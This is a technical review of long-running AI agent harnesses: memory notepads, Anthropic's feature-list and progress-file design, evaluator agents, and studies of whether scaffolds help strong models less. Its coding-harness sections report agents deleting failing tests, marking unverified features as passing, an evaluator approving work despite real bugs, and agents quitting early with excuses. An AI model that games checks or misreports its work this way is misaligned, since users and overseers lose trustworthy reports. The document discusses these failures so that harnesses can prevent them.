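Another difference is whether the notes give the agent information it would otherwise lose or struggle to find, as they do in *HyMem* (2026) and *PRO-LONG*. In *HyMem*, the harness condenses the history, and structured notes preserve milestones and current goals. Removing the notes lowered success by 9.0 points on one benchmark and by 18.6 on another, to 13.4%. *PRO-LONG* keeps a complete log that the agent can search. It beat a plain coding agent by an average of 18.0 points on the public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than specialised harnesses.

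Memory from earlier work can also help. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), one agent tried 40 phone tasks three times each. It solved 45% of them at least once with its lessons from past sessions and 25% without them, a difference of eight tasks. But the text from memory has to fit the current step. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), an agent without memory solved 90% of its tasks, and retrieving whole successful runs made it do worse. An outline of the stages of the work raised success to 92% and cut the average run from over 21 steps to 16.4. *MemPO* (2026) found that A-MEM, which retrieves stored notes, used fewer tokens than ReAct but did not perform significantly better.

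The newer system *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained controller to store experience as vectors instead of text and feed them to a fixed model. On AlfWorld, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 scored 19.0% without memory, 32.8% with a system that retrieves written memories, and 73.3% with ActiveMem. We can learn little about notepads from this comparison, because the controller was trained with rewards and the text system was not. As with Self-Direction's adapters, people can't read these vectors.

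On present evidence, memory is most useful when it restores information that has left the context, or when it brings up a relevant fact just before the agent makes a decision. It also seems to help if the acting agent doesn't have to stop to write notes. There is no good evidence for giving an agent a notepad by default while it can still read its whole history, and Khanal's results suggest that doing so causes slight harm. The paper's recommendation is narrower than its abstract. It advises against "naive episodic memory" on long tasks and proposes testing notes that expire or belong to one subtask.

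## Anthropic's coding harness: task lists and progress files

Khanal's scratchpad repeated text that the agent could still read, but an agent that starts a new session can't read the last one, so a written record matters more there. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes the record that Anthropic's engineers designed for software projects too large for one context window. A second post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, reported in March 2026 which parts of that design newer models still needed.

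### Why agents left applications unfinished

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows with compaction, could not build a professional-quality web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. Early in a project, the agent tried to build everything at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so it began the next session with half-written code and no explanation. It then had to guess what had happened and spend much of the session getting the basic application to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because its summaries did not always contain clear instructions.

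The other failure came later, when a new session would see working features and declare the whole job done. The five-word request didn't define "done", so the agent could judge only by the state of the code.

### The files that connect sessions

Anthropic's remedy gives the first session different instructions from all later ones. The company calls the first agent the initializer and the later ones coding agents. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a software company's review of the post, they are the same agent with different prompts. The initializer leaves four things for its successors:

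- The feature list expands the request into requirements that an agent can test, more than 200 of them for the claude.ai clone. Each entry has a description, a series of steps for checking it and a field called "passes", which starts as false.
- The progress file is a log in which each session records what it did.
- The start-up script launches the application, so later sessions don't have to work out how.
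- The version history, kept with the standard tool Git, shows every change to the code and lets an agent undo a bad one.

One entry reads "New chat button creates a fresh conversation". It has five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

The list makes it clear whether the application is finished, because work remains as long as any entry is false. Each later session may work on only one feature, which stops the agent from attempting everything at once. The agent must also leave the code in a state that another developer could build on.

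This works only if the agent leaves the list intact. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's overview, describes a common failure in which an agent deletes failing tests so that the remaining ones pass. Anthropic's prompt therefore states that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The JSON format also gives modest protection.

A good progress file also records what didn't work. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), the hand-off includes a dated log of each attempt, the bug that followed, the fix and whether the fix worked. A separate document describes how the project's files fit together. A new session could learn the current state from the code alone, but not which approaches had already failed.

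### One session, step by step

Suppose the entry for the new-chat button is still false when a session begins.

1. The agent checks which directory it is in, then reads the progress file, the version history and the feature list.
2. It runs the start-up script and tests the basics. In the claude.ai clone, it started a chat, sent a message and checked that a reply arrived. If the previous session broke something, the agent finds out before building on top of it.
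3. It picks one feature that is still false, here the new-chat button.
4. It writes the code, opens the application in a browser that it controls through a program called Puppeteer, and follows the five steps as a user would.
5. If every step succeeds, it changes "passes" to true, saves the code in the version history and updates the progress file.
6. If any entry is still false, the harness starts another session with an empty context window.

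The browser in step 4 matters because Claude otherwise tended to mark features as complete after testing pieces of code or sending requests directly to the server, even when the features didn't work for a user. However, the browser tool could not show Claude a browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

A mark in the list is therefore only as reliable as the check behind it. If each of 200 features independently had a 2% chance of being wrongly marked as passing, about four would be broken on average, and the chance that every mark was correct would be 0.98^200, or about 2%. Later sessions choose from the features still marked false, so an agent would probably notice a wrongly passed feature only if the test at the start of a session happened to cover it.

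ZenML notes that Anthropic gave no success rates and no figure for how much of each session the agent spends on set-up. Anthropic tuned the approach for web applications and left open whether it suits other work, such as scientific research.

### Stopping early near the context limit

The feature list gives an agent a reason to continue, but the agent may still stop because it expects to run out of context, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Prabaker and Wilson say this model was more aware of the tokens it had used and of the approaching limit, which may have caused its "context anxiety".

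Oddly, resets stopped the habit but compaction didn't, even though compaction also frees space. Anthropic credits the clean slate that a reset gives, but doesn't identify what in a compacted context triggers the habit. The summary may trigger it by showing the model that it has already been working for a long time. However, resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and add delays.

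Compaction also makes an agent's original goal shorter and vaguer as the harness repeatedly summarizes it, according to Osmani. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a particular requirement, the requirement would survive ten compactions only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A file that the agent rereads word for word doesn't decay like this, which is a good reason to keep the feature list in a run without resets, whichever model is used.

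Storing the full history would also protect the details, provided the agent looks them up. Anthropic's hosted service for long runs keeps a complete log outside the context window for this purpose. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness removed old tool results from the context and gave agents a tool to retrieve them. The agents rarely used the tool, and it did not help them solve more tasks. That harness left retrieval up to the model, whereas reading the feature list is part of the routine at the start of every session.

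According to Anthropic's March post, context anxiety had largely gone with Opus 4.5, but in the talk Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Either way, the engineers could drop the resets.

Agents still stop early for other reasons. Anthropic's advice on long scientific tasks describes "agentic laziness" in its current models, which sometimes finish part of a job and then stop with an excuse, such as that it is late. Osmani relays a report from Cursor, which makes a code editor, that Anthropic's Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts in long autonomous work, and that a GPT model did better.

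The usual remedy is the Ralph loop, popularised by the developer Geoffrey Huntley. When the agent announces that it is finished, the harness sends it back to work and asks whether it is really done. Anthropic reports that the agent then acknowledges that the work falls short and continues. Osmani trusts these answers less because models answer "yes" too often. The version he describes runs tests after every round and updates the task list from the results, so the decision to stop doesn't depend only on the agent's answer.

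Pressing an agent to finish may also lead it to break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure rule violations by agents that have a to-do tool and receive automatic messages telling them to reread the request and continue. One control condition sends only the line that identifies the message as automatic, which separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of an extra turn. Harness developers evidently still expect agents to stop early, because the default prompt in these tests tells models such as Google's Gemma 4 to keep working until the task is complete.

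### Planner, generator and evaluator

In the November harness, the coding agent judged its own work. In the March harness, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran divided the work among three agents. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator wrote the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it and checked the server and the stored data.

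Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract":

1. The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it.
2. The evaluator reviews the proposal and asks for changes if the scope or the tests are wrong.
3. They exchange files until they agree, and only then does the generator write code.
4. The evaluator tests the result against the contract. It also grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.
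5. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults to fix.

The contract makes a broad specification testable without requiring the planner to foresee every technical detail. It also defines "finished" before the generator produces any work, so that the work doesn't influence the definition.

Early versions of Rajasekaran's separate evaluator found real bugs, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. He read the logs for places where its judgement differed from his, then rewrote its prompt. It took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. He claims only that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

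Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full record but preferred a short structured hand-off, since an evaluator that reads the generator's reasoning may adopt the generator's mistaken confidence. The arrangement fits what Huang's team found about self-correction, because the evaluator uses the application and so adds evidence that a review of the generator's own text would lack.

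### A game maker built twice

Rajasekaran asked for a tool to make retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (small images), behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a playable test mode. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a single agent and once inside the full harness.

The single agent's version looked plausible at first. The test mode displayed the characters, but they did not respond to any key, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken.

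In the other run, the planner turned the request into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint alone contained 27 criteria for the level editor. The evaluator found faults that are easy to miss when reading code, including a delete key that failed because of a logic error. The finished game was playable, though the character sank into a platform after a jump and a wall blocked part of one level. Prabaker says the run took about six hours and cost about $200. That was over 20 times the cost of the single agent's run, which must therefore have cost less than $10.

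The user had asked for a playable test mode, so the single agent missed an explicit part of its goal. The evaluator could hardly miss it, because it had to play the game. But each arrangement was run only once. If both had a 50% chance of producing a playable game, this result would occur a quarter of the time. The logs make chance a less likely explanation, since they show the evaluator finding specific faults and the generator fixing them. They don't show whether a single agent with $200 to spend, or one told to play its own game, would have done as well.

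### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

| Part of the harness | First harness (Sonnet 4.5) | Game maker (Opus 4.5) | Music program (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Between sessions | Removed, compaction instead | Compaction |
| Work divided into single features | Yes | Yes, as sprints | Removed |
| Written definition of the product | Feature list | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
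| Separate evaluator | No | After every sprint | After the build, then further rounds |
| Shared files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and asked for a browser-based music production program. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without being given one feature at a time. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

He kept the planner because, without it, the generator started coding straight away and built a less complete application. He also kept the evaluator, but moved its work to after the build. Its first review praised the design but found that two features in the specification were missing: users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. Its second review found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

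Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Tasks that needed one with Opus 4.5 often did not need one with Opus 4.6. This is plausible, but the sprints were removed at the same time as the model and the task changed, and he reports no run of Opus 4.5 on the music program. Prabaker says the music program cost roughly half as much as earlier runs but notes that it was a different task.

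The evidence in both posts comes from a company describing its own product. In the March post, one developer wrote the requests, adjusted the harness and judged the results. Prabaker calls the full harness an expensive experiment and names no internal production tool that it built from start to finish. Wilson considers the harness mainly suitable for new projects unless a team adapts and tests it thoroughly. Prabaker also says the evaluator's grades are not very comparable between products or even between runs, so they can't replace a controlled measurement.

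The reported faults are easier to trust than the overall verdict, because whether a game responds to the arrow keys can be checked objectively. Anthropic also had little to gain from reporting that it had removed components of its own harness.

### Controlled tests of to-do tools and instruction files

Fan and colleagues come closest to a proper test of a task list. They built a simple coding harness that let them switch a planning tool on or off without changing anything else. With the tool on, the agent has to write a plan before acting and can update it at any time. The harness adds the current plan to the model's input on every turn but doesn't keep old copies in the history. Switching the tool off removes the planning instructions, the reminders and the plan.

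They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the weaker models, the plan kept runs going long enough for the agent to attempt a change to the code, which raised both success and cost. With the stronger ones, it mainly cut repeated checks after the change, so runs became cheaper while accuracy hardly changed. In both cases the plan affected when an agent stopped, which supports the part of Anthropic's account about declaring victory too soon. But a completed list can also lead an agent to stop before making a useful check.

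*CP-Agent* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Its agent turns a puzzle or scheduling problem into a program for a constraint solver, software that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried 20 easy and 20 hard problems three times each, with and without a to-do tool. The averages below for hard problems come from the study's results for individual problems.

| Problems | Solved runs, no list | Solved runs, with list | Average tokens, no list | Average tokens, with list |
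|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 15,000 | 44,000 |
| Hard | 52 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 209,000 | 295,000 |

Seven fewer successes out of 60 could be chance, but the results varied by problem. Haiku did better on three hard problems with the list, including a number crossword that it solved twice with the list and never without it. It did worse on five. It solved three of those five, including the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, in every run without the list and in none with it. On a basketball schedule with nine groups of rules, where a list ought to be useful, the runs with the list failed after using 181,000 tokens on average, while the successful runs without it used 752,000. The list evidently didn't keep the agent working until it found a solution.

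The history stayed in the context window throughout these runs, so the list gave the agent no information it couldn't already read. As with Khanal's scratchpad, the agent spent effort keeping a record it didn't need. The tool is off by default in the published version of *CP-Agent*.

Two other studies removed more than a task list. *FS-Researcher* (2026) removed the persistent workspace from agents that write research reports, but still let them revise the report. Their scores fell by 7.95 points for insight and 3.58 for comprehensiveness. The workspace held both the state of the task and the collected evidence, and losing the evidence could explain much of the drop. *LH-Bench* (2026) removed a written workflow from three coding agents that turned visual designs into code. On a five-point scale, scores fell by 0.87 points for OpenAI's Codex, 0.15 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Google's Gemini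 CLI. The comparison used seven pairs of runs in total, and without the workflow Claude Code scored higher on building and checking its work.

Many software projects now contain an instruction file for agents, often named AGENTS.md, with the project's conventions and commands. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison, between no file, a file written by a model and a file written by the project's developers. It measures how many tasks agents resolve, how many steps they take and what the runs cost. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), two agents attempt each task three times under three ways of supplying the project's context, and hidden tests check whether the code works. These measures can help show whether a file is worth having, but not whether it makes an agent follow its instructions, because an agent that ignored every convention in the file would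 still pass if its code worked.

### Does the list hold the agent to its goal?

The initializer writes the task list at the start, when it has the least information, and every later session treats the list as settled. Wilson said that the first harness could produce hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The agent would then be consistent from one session to the next but would not build what the user wanted.

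The planner can also expand the goal. The user who asked for a game maker named four features, but the planner's specification contained 16, including sound effects and an assistant that designs levels. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so the additions came more from his instructions than from the user's request. In later sessions, the agent had no reason to treat these additions as less important than the playable test mode.

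A criterion can affect the work in ways its writer didn't intend. In Rajasekaran's earlier experiments with website design, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Some things people care about are also hard to list as criteria. Claude could operate every control in the music program, but it cannot hear, and the human listeners thought the music was poor.

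The March harness does return to the goal in one respect. It regularly inserts the original specification into the sessions of both the generator and the evaluator, so they have a broader reference than each sprint contract. This protects against drift from the specification, but not against errors in the specification about what the user wanted, because no agent in the harness goes back to the user to ask.

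In some projects the agent may also edit the document that defines the goal. For a cosmology program, Anthropic describes a plan file with a target of 0.1% accuracy in the program's main scientific results, and a separate progress file that serves as the agent's lab notes. Osmani describes the plan as a document that the agent revises as it learns. Revising the plan lets the agent correct a bad early decision, which a fixed feature list doesn't allow, but it also lets the agent lower a target it can't reach. A numerical target helps because anyone can compare the final result with the number in the first version of the file.

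Of the three tests, the harness does best on carrying work into later sessions, as long as someone has written the work down. The opening test and the evaluator can expose some false marks. Neither post describes anyone pressing the agent to abandon the specification, so there is no evidence of how it responds to pressure. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as its context window fills, and a feature list restores only the instructions that someone turned into entries. The prompt banned editing tests because the engineers had anticipated that shortcut. If a user mentions once that the agent must never touch the live customer database, and nobody records it, the next session will begin without that rule.

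## Whether scaffolds help strong models less than weak ones

Anthropic dropped components of its coding harness as Claude improved, which fits a common prediction that stronger models should gain little from scaffolds because they can already do what the scaffolds help with. A task list, for example, would help a model that loses its place but would only add tokens for one that doesn't. If the prediction is right, many of these aids will become unnecessary as models improve.

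The prediction that scaffolds help strong models less than weak ones can mean that the gain from a scaffold (the success rate with it minus the success rate without it) shrinks as models get stronger, or that the choice between scaffolds matters less for a strong model. Either can be true without the other. A weak model that does well with one scaffold and badly with another is very sensitive to the choice, even if scaffolds don't help it on average.

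Confirming either claim requires several models of different strength, the same tasks and tools for all of them, and tasks hard enough that the strongest model still fails often. The trend must also be larger than chance alone would produce. Each gain is a difference between two noisy success rates, so the predicted differences between gains are noisier still. The gains from Khanal's notepad showed no clear trend of this kind across ten models.

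### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the most direct test. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks each short answer. Starace filed the predictions and the analysis plan publicly before collecting data, a practice called pre-registration, which keeps a researcher from fitting the hypothesis to the results. There were four predictions:

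1. On Level 1, the easiest questions, at least one model would score 10 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst.
2. The three frontier models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than the mid-tier models.
3. A multi-agent scaffold would beat ReAct on the harder Level 2 questions but not on Level 1.
4. Planning first would help most on tasks that involve reading files.

The study compared three scaffolds, each using the same model for every role. ReAct is the usual single loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the multi-agent design, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that contains the plan.

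Starace ran five models with their reasoning modes switched off, on 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions, three times each. A mismatch between Anthropic's interface and its software library ended 314 Claude runs, all in the two planning scaffolds. The table excludes those runs and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Level 1, ReAct | Level 1, with rater | Level 1, plan then execute | Level 2, ReAct | Level 2, with rater | Level 2, plan then execute |
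|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrinks as the Claude models get stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps don't shrink: they are 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. In a regression over all the runs, scaffold effects differed between models (p < 0.0001), but Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the other models. Starace therefore rejects the prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to scaffolds.

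Opus's gap is 28 points if the interrupted runs are left out and 14 points if they count as wrong answers. The true gap is probably between the two. The fault occurred after the harness had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so it probably interrupted long, difficult runs more often, and leaving those out inflates the planning scaffolds' scores. If Opus's 43 interrupted runs with the rater had succeeded as often as its ReAct runs did, the gap would be about 23 points.

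A more serious problem is that ReAct ran with different tools. It had a browser but no search tool or text editor, while the planning scaffolds had search and an editor but no browser. Starace acknowledges that no comparison with ReAct can separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and comparing only those two gives quite a different result. Haiku scored 25 points higher with the rater on Level 1 and 26 points higher on Level 2. The other four models' scores differed by at most 4.3 points, except that Gemini scored 10.9 points higher on Level 2 with a plan alone.

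Where the tools were equal, the weakest model was the most sensitive to scaffolding, as predicted. But this doesn't mean scaffolding helped it, since a plan written without tools halved Haiku's Level 1 score compared with ReAct.

Only the Claude models gained clearly from the rater on Level 2. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus beat their ReAct scores by 19, 22 and 28 points. Gemini gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, and both gains could be chance. Starace concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength. That may be right, but with only one model each from Google and OpenAI, the data can't separate the effect of a family from that of a single model. The tool difference may also have hurt Claude in particular. Gemini gained 17 points from planning first, so scaffolds also helped outside the Claude family.

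### Five components in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched the parts of a scaffold on and off separately. Five components give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each component is a short block of text in the system prompt:

- Planning asks the model to plan its search for information before each action.
- Tool use describes the commands for searching and for submitting an answer.
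- Memory tells the model to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information.
- Structured reasoning sets out headings for each step, such as evidence and gaps.
- Reflection has the model ask itself after each observation whether it is getting closer.

Memory here is therefore an instruction rather than a store outside the context. The agents had at most four steps. The table gives scores on 100 HotpotQA questions for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Each score measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, with 1 being a perfect match.

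| Components | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use alone | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 |

The best set of components depends on the model. The small model did best with tools alone, and the large one did best with tools and reflection. Liu repeated the main comparisons for the small model with ten random seeds. It averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, a drop of 24%. (Liu reports the same difference as 32% of the lower score.) Of the components that Liu added to tool use one at a time, only reflection clearly lowered the average, to 0.193.

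To find which components interfere overall, Liu computed each one's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all the combinations it could join. For the small model on HotpotQA, the values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Of the two negative values, only planning's was clearly below zero. The value for tool use is inflated because the tool-use block also contains the instructions for submitting an answer.

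The best set also changes with the task. On GSM8K's mathematics questions, the small model scored 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five components and 22% with tool use alone. Adding reflection alone raised accuracy to 33%, so the published scores don't support Liu's warning that a developer who added one component at a time would stop at tool use and miss the best set.

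Liu's broader claim is that some smaller set of components matched or beat the full scaffold in every setting. This is weaker than it sounds because the full scaffold is compared with as many as 31 other combinations, and the highest of many noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if all the combinations are equally good. Only the HotpotQA result for the small model comes from repeated runs.

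The study gives mixed evidence for the prediction. Among combinations that included tool use, scores varied by 0.14 for the small Llama model and by 0.09 for the large one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. So the choice of components mattered less for more capable models. But reflection hurt the small Llama model and helped the large one, so its benefit grew with capability. Haiku's flat scores are also odd, because the large Llama model scored higher. Something other than the scaffold, perhaps the four-step limit or the word-overlap scoring, may have held Haiku near 0.40.

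### A playbook for phone agents

The clearest support for the prediction comes from phone agents that work from screenshots. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave such an agent a "playbook" of facts about how apps behave. The agent predicts what each tap will do. After the tap, a model compares the before and after screenshots and writes a general fact, for example that the three-dot icon opens the app's menu. The harness shows the agent this fact when a later task has the same kind of goal and a similar screen. MAPLE also has an editable working memory, where the agent can keep a code copied from one app until it needs it in another.

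The baseline agent used the same model and similar prompts but had no playbook, working memory or prediction step, so the comparison can't separate the playbook's effect from that of the other two. The researchers tested both agents on 161 tasks from MobileWorld, most of which involve several apps, and 116 shorter ones from AndroidWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last column is the net share of the baseline's AndroidWorld failures that MAPLE removed.

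| Model | MobileWorld, baseline | MobileWorld, MAPLE | AndroidWorld, baseline | AndroidWorld, MAPLE | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14.3 | 28.0 | 45.3 | 51.7 | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.5 | 28.0 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 31.7 | 39.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 | 60.2 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7 | 59.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 13% |
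| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 19% |

On MobileWorld the four weaker models improved, Opus's score didn't change, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost three points. That loss is five tasks out of 161, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the "scaffolding paradox" and explain it by saying that a strong model can get out of trouble by exploring, but the playbook's rules steer it away from doing so. They note that Gemini 3.6 Flash's runs became shorter with MAPLE, from 21.7 to 20.4 steps. But runs also became shorter for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved more tasks, so shorter runs aren't evidence that the playbook cut off useful exploration.

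Weak models also did not always improve. With a minimal thinking budget, MAPLE lowered Gemini 3 Flash-Lite's score on MobileWorld from 29.2% to 22.4%. With a high budget, the same model gained 7.5 points from MAPLE. A model needs some capacity to use a playbook, and Haiku's trouble with a plan written in advance may have a similar cause.

All six models gained on AndroidWorld, including the two that gained nothing on MobileWorld. Wang and colleagues suggest that AndroidWorld's more predictable tasks reward following rules. Gemma gained 6.4 points and Opus gained 4.3, but this difference is not good evidence that scaffolds help strong models less, because Opus had less room to improve.

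### How a ceiling can mimic the effect

Suppose an aid repairs a quarter of any model's failures. A weak model that solves 40% of its tasks fails on 60%, so the aid raises its score by 15 points, to 55%. A strong model that solves 88% fails on 12%, so it gains 3 points and reaches 91%. The weak model gains five times as many points, although the aid repairs the same share of failures for both.

Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are broken and can't be solved by any agent, so the highest possible score is 90%. The aid repairs a quarter of the failures on the other tasks. The weak model rises from 40% to 52.5% and the strong one from 88% to 88.5%. A reader who doesn't know about the broken tasks would conclude that the strong model is too capable to benefit much from the aid.

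Wang and colleagues identify 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks that agents can hardly ever pass, for reasons such as a media app that hangs while loading or a checker that looks for the wrong filename. That puts the practical ceiling near 89%, so Opus began only about 11 points below it. Of the six models, Opus gained the most by share of failures removed (19%), but Gemma gained the most in percentage points. Neither measure is simply correct, but because the trend reverses depending on which one is used, it is poor evidence for the prediction.

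Easy tasks also leave little room for scaffolds to help. On GAIA, Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered every Level 2 question with an attached document correctly using ReAct, so planning could not raise their scores on those questions. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only 16 such questions, the study's test of planning for file-reading tasks is weak evidence. Room to improve may also explain Opus's results, since it scored 56% on Level 2 with ReAct and 83% on Level 1.

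A floor effect can make scaffolds appear to help strong models more than weak ones. If a task requires several skills and a scaffold supplies one, a very weak model still fails because it lacks the others, so it appears not to benefit. A stronger model that lacked only that skill would now succeed.

The ceiling objection is weaker for MobileWorld, because Opus failed more than a third of its tasks both with and without MAPLE. Opus's flat score there is therefore the best evidence in these studies for the prediction. But the best score Wang and colleagues list for any agent is 66.5%, so some of the remaining tasks may be beyond all current agents.

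### When the aid doesn't suit the model

Models differ in strength and in the kinds of help they have learned to use, but the prediction accounts only for strength. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from interchangeable parts for simulated deliveries, housework and navigation. They report that well-matched parts narrow the gap between models. In DeliveryBench, which scores agents by hourly profit, Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters came closer to stronger models with a suitable memory and reasoning method.

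This fits the prediction, but the gap between weak and strong models has narrowed only if it stays smaller when both get a good harness. A weak model in a good harness may come close to a strong model in a plain one. Stronger models still generally earned more when each model ran in its best configuration. Picking each model's best configuration from many after seeing the results also exaggerates the scores.

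The same memory can help much more with one way of reasoning than with another. As a ReAct agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini earned 8.54 per hour with a simple memory and 30.67 with MemoryBank, which keeps raw records, summaries and general lessons. When the model reasoned step by step in a single pass, MemoryBank's advantage was smaller and less regular.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to earn more on DeliveryBench. One version learned from rewards alone (a method called GRPO). Another also summarized its history every eight actions during training (SUPO). The table shows each trained version's hourly profit as a ReAct agent with different memories.

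| Memory | Before training | Trained on rewards | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

The two trained versions performed almost equally well with a simple memory. The three richer memories lowered the profit of the version trained on rewards alone and raised the profit of the version trained with summaries. The differences are small enough that the experiment needs repeating, but they were in the same direction for all three memories. Two models of similar ability can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same aid, depending on whether their training included something like it.

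This complicates any comparison between generations of models. If a new model gains nothing from an old scaffold, the model may no longer need the help, or its training may have accustomed it to a different scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues raised the second possibility when specially trained coding models did worse in unfamiliar harnesses. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to try several versions of the scaffold with each model, as *AgentSpec* does, and test the best version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

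### Task success and keeping to a goal

All four studies measure whether agents complete tasks, and the questions in GAIA and HotpotQA don't pressure an agent to abandon its goal, so these results can't show whether a strong model still needs an aid to keep a commitment.

Even reliability across repeated runs gets little attention. Starace ran every question three times but used the repeats to estimate average accuracy, not how often an agent was right all three times. In the same study, among Level 2 runs where the agent met a tool error, it still reached the correct answer in 38% with ReAct, 57% with the rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. Some of that difference reflects the planning scaffolds' higher overall accuracy, since an agent that answers more questions correctly will also do so more often after an error.

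MobileWorld comes a little closer to testing whether an agent holds to what the user wants. In 44 of its tasks, the user leaves out something the agent needs, such as a phone number or what counts as a "useless" file, and the agent should ask rather than guess. A rule in the prompt about when to ask raised the number of these tasks the Gemini 3 Flash baseline solved from 14 to 23, and MAPLE's memory and predictions raised it to 30.

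Gemma, one of the weaker models, went from 3 solved tasks to 13 with MAPLE, while Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed at 28 and Opus went from 27 to 26. This fits the prediction that scaffolds help strong models less. But every agent already had the rule about stopping to ask in its prompt, so the results can't show whether a strong model would stop to ask without it.

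## What happens when agents reread their own mistakes

An agent's mistakes usually stay in its context, so the model rereads them before every later action. Compaction, context resets and progress files all change what it rereads. Whether a harness should remove a mistake from the context depends on how the mistake does damage. Its text can mislead the model, but the mistake may also have changed a file or database, and deleting the text doesn't undo that change.

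### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simple task to study how reading past mistakes affects a model. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. In the main experiments the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

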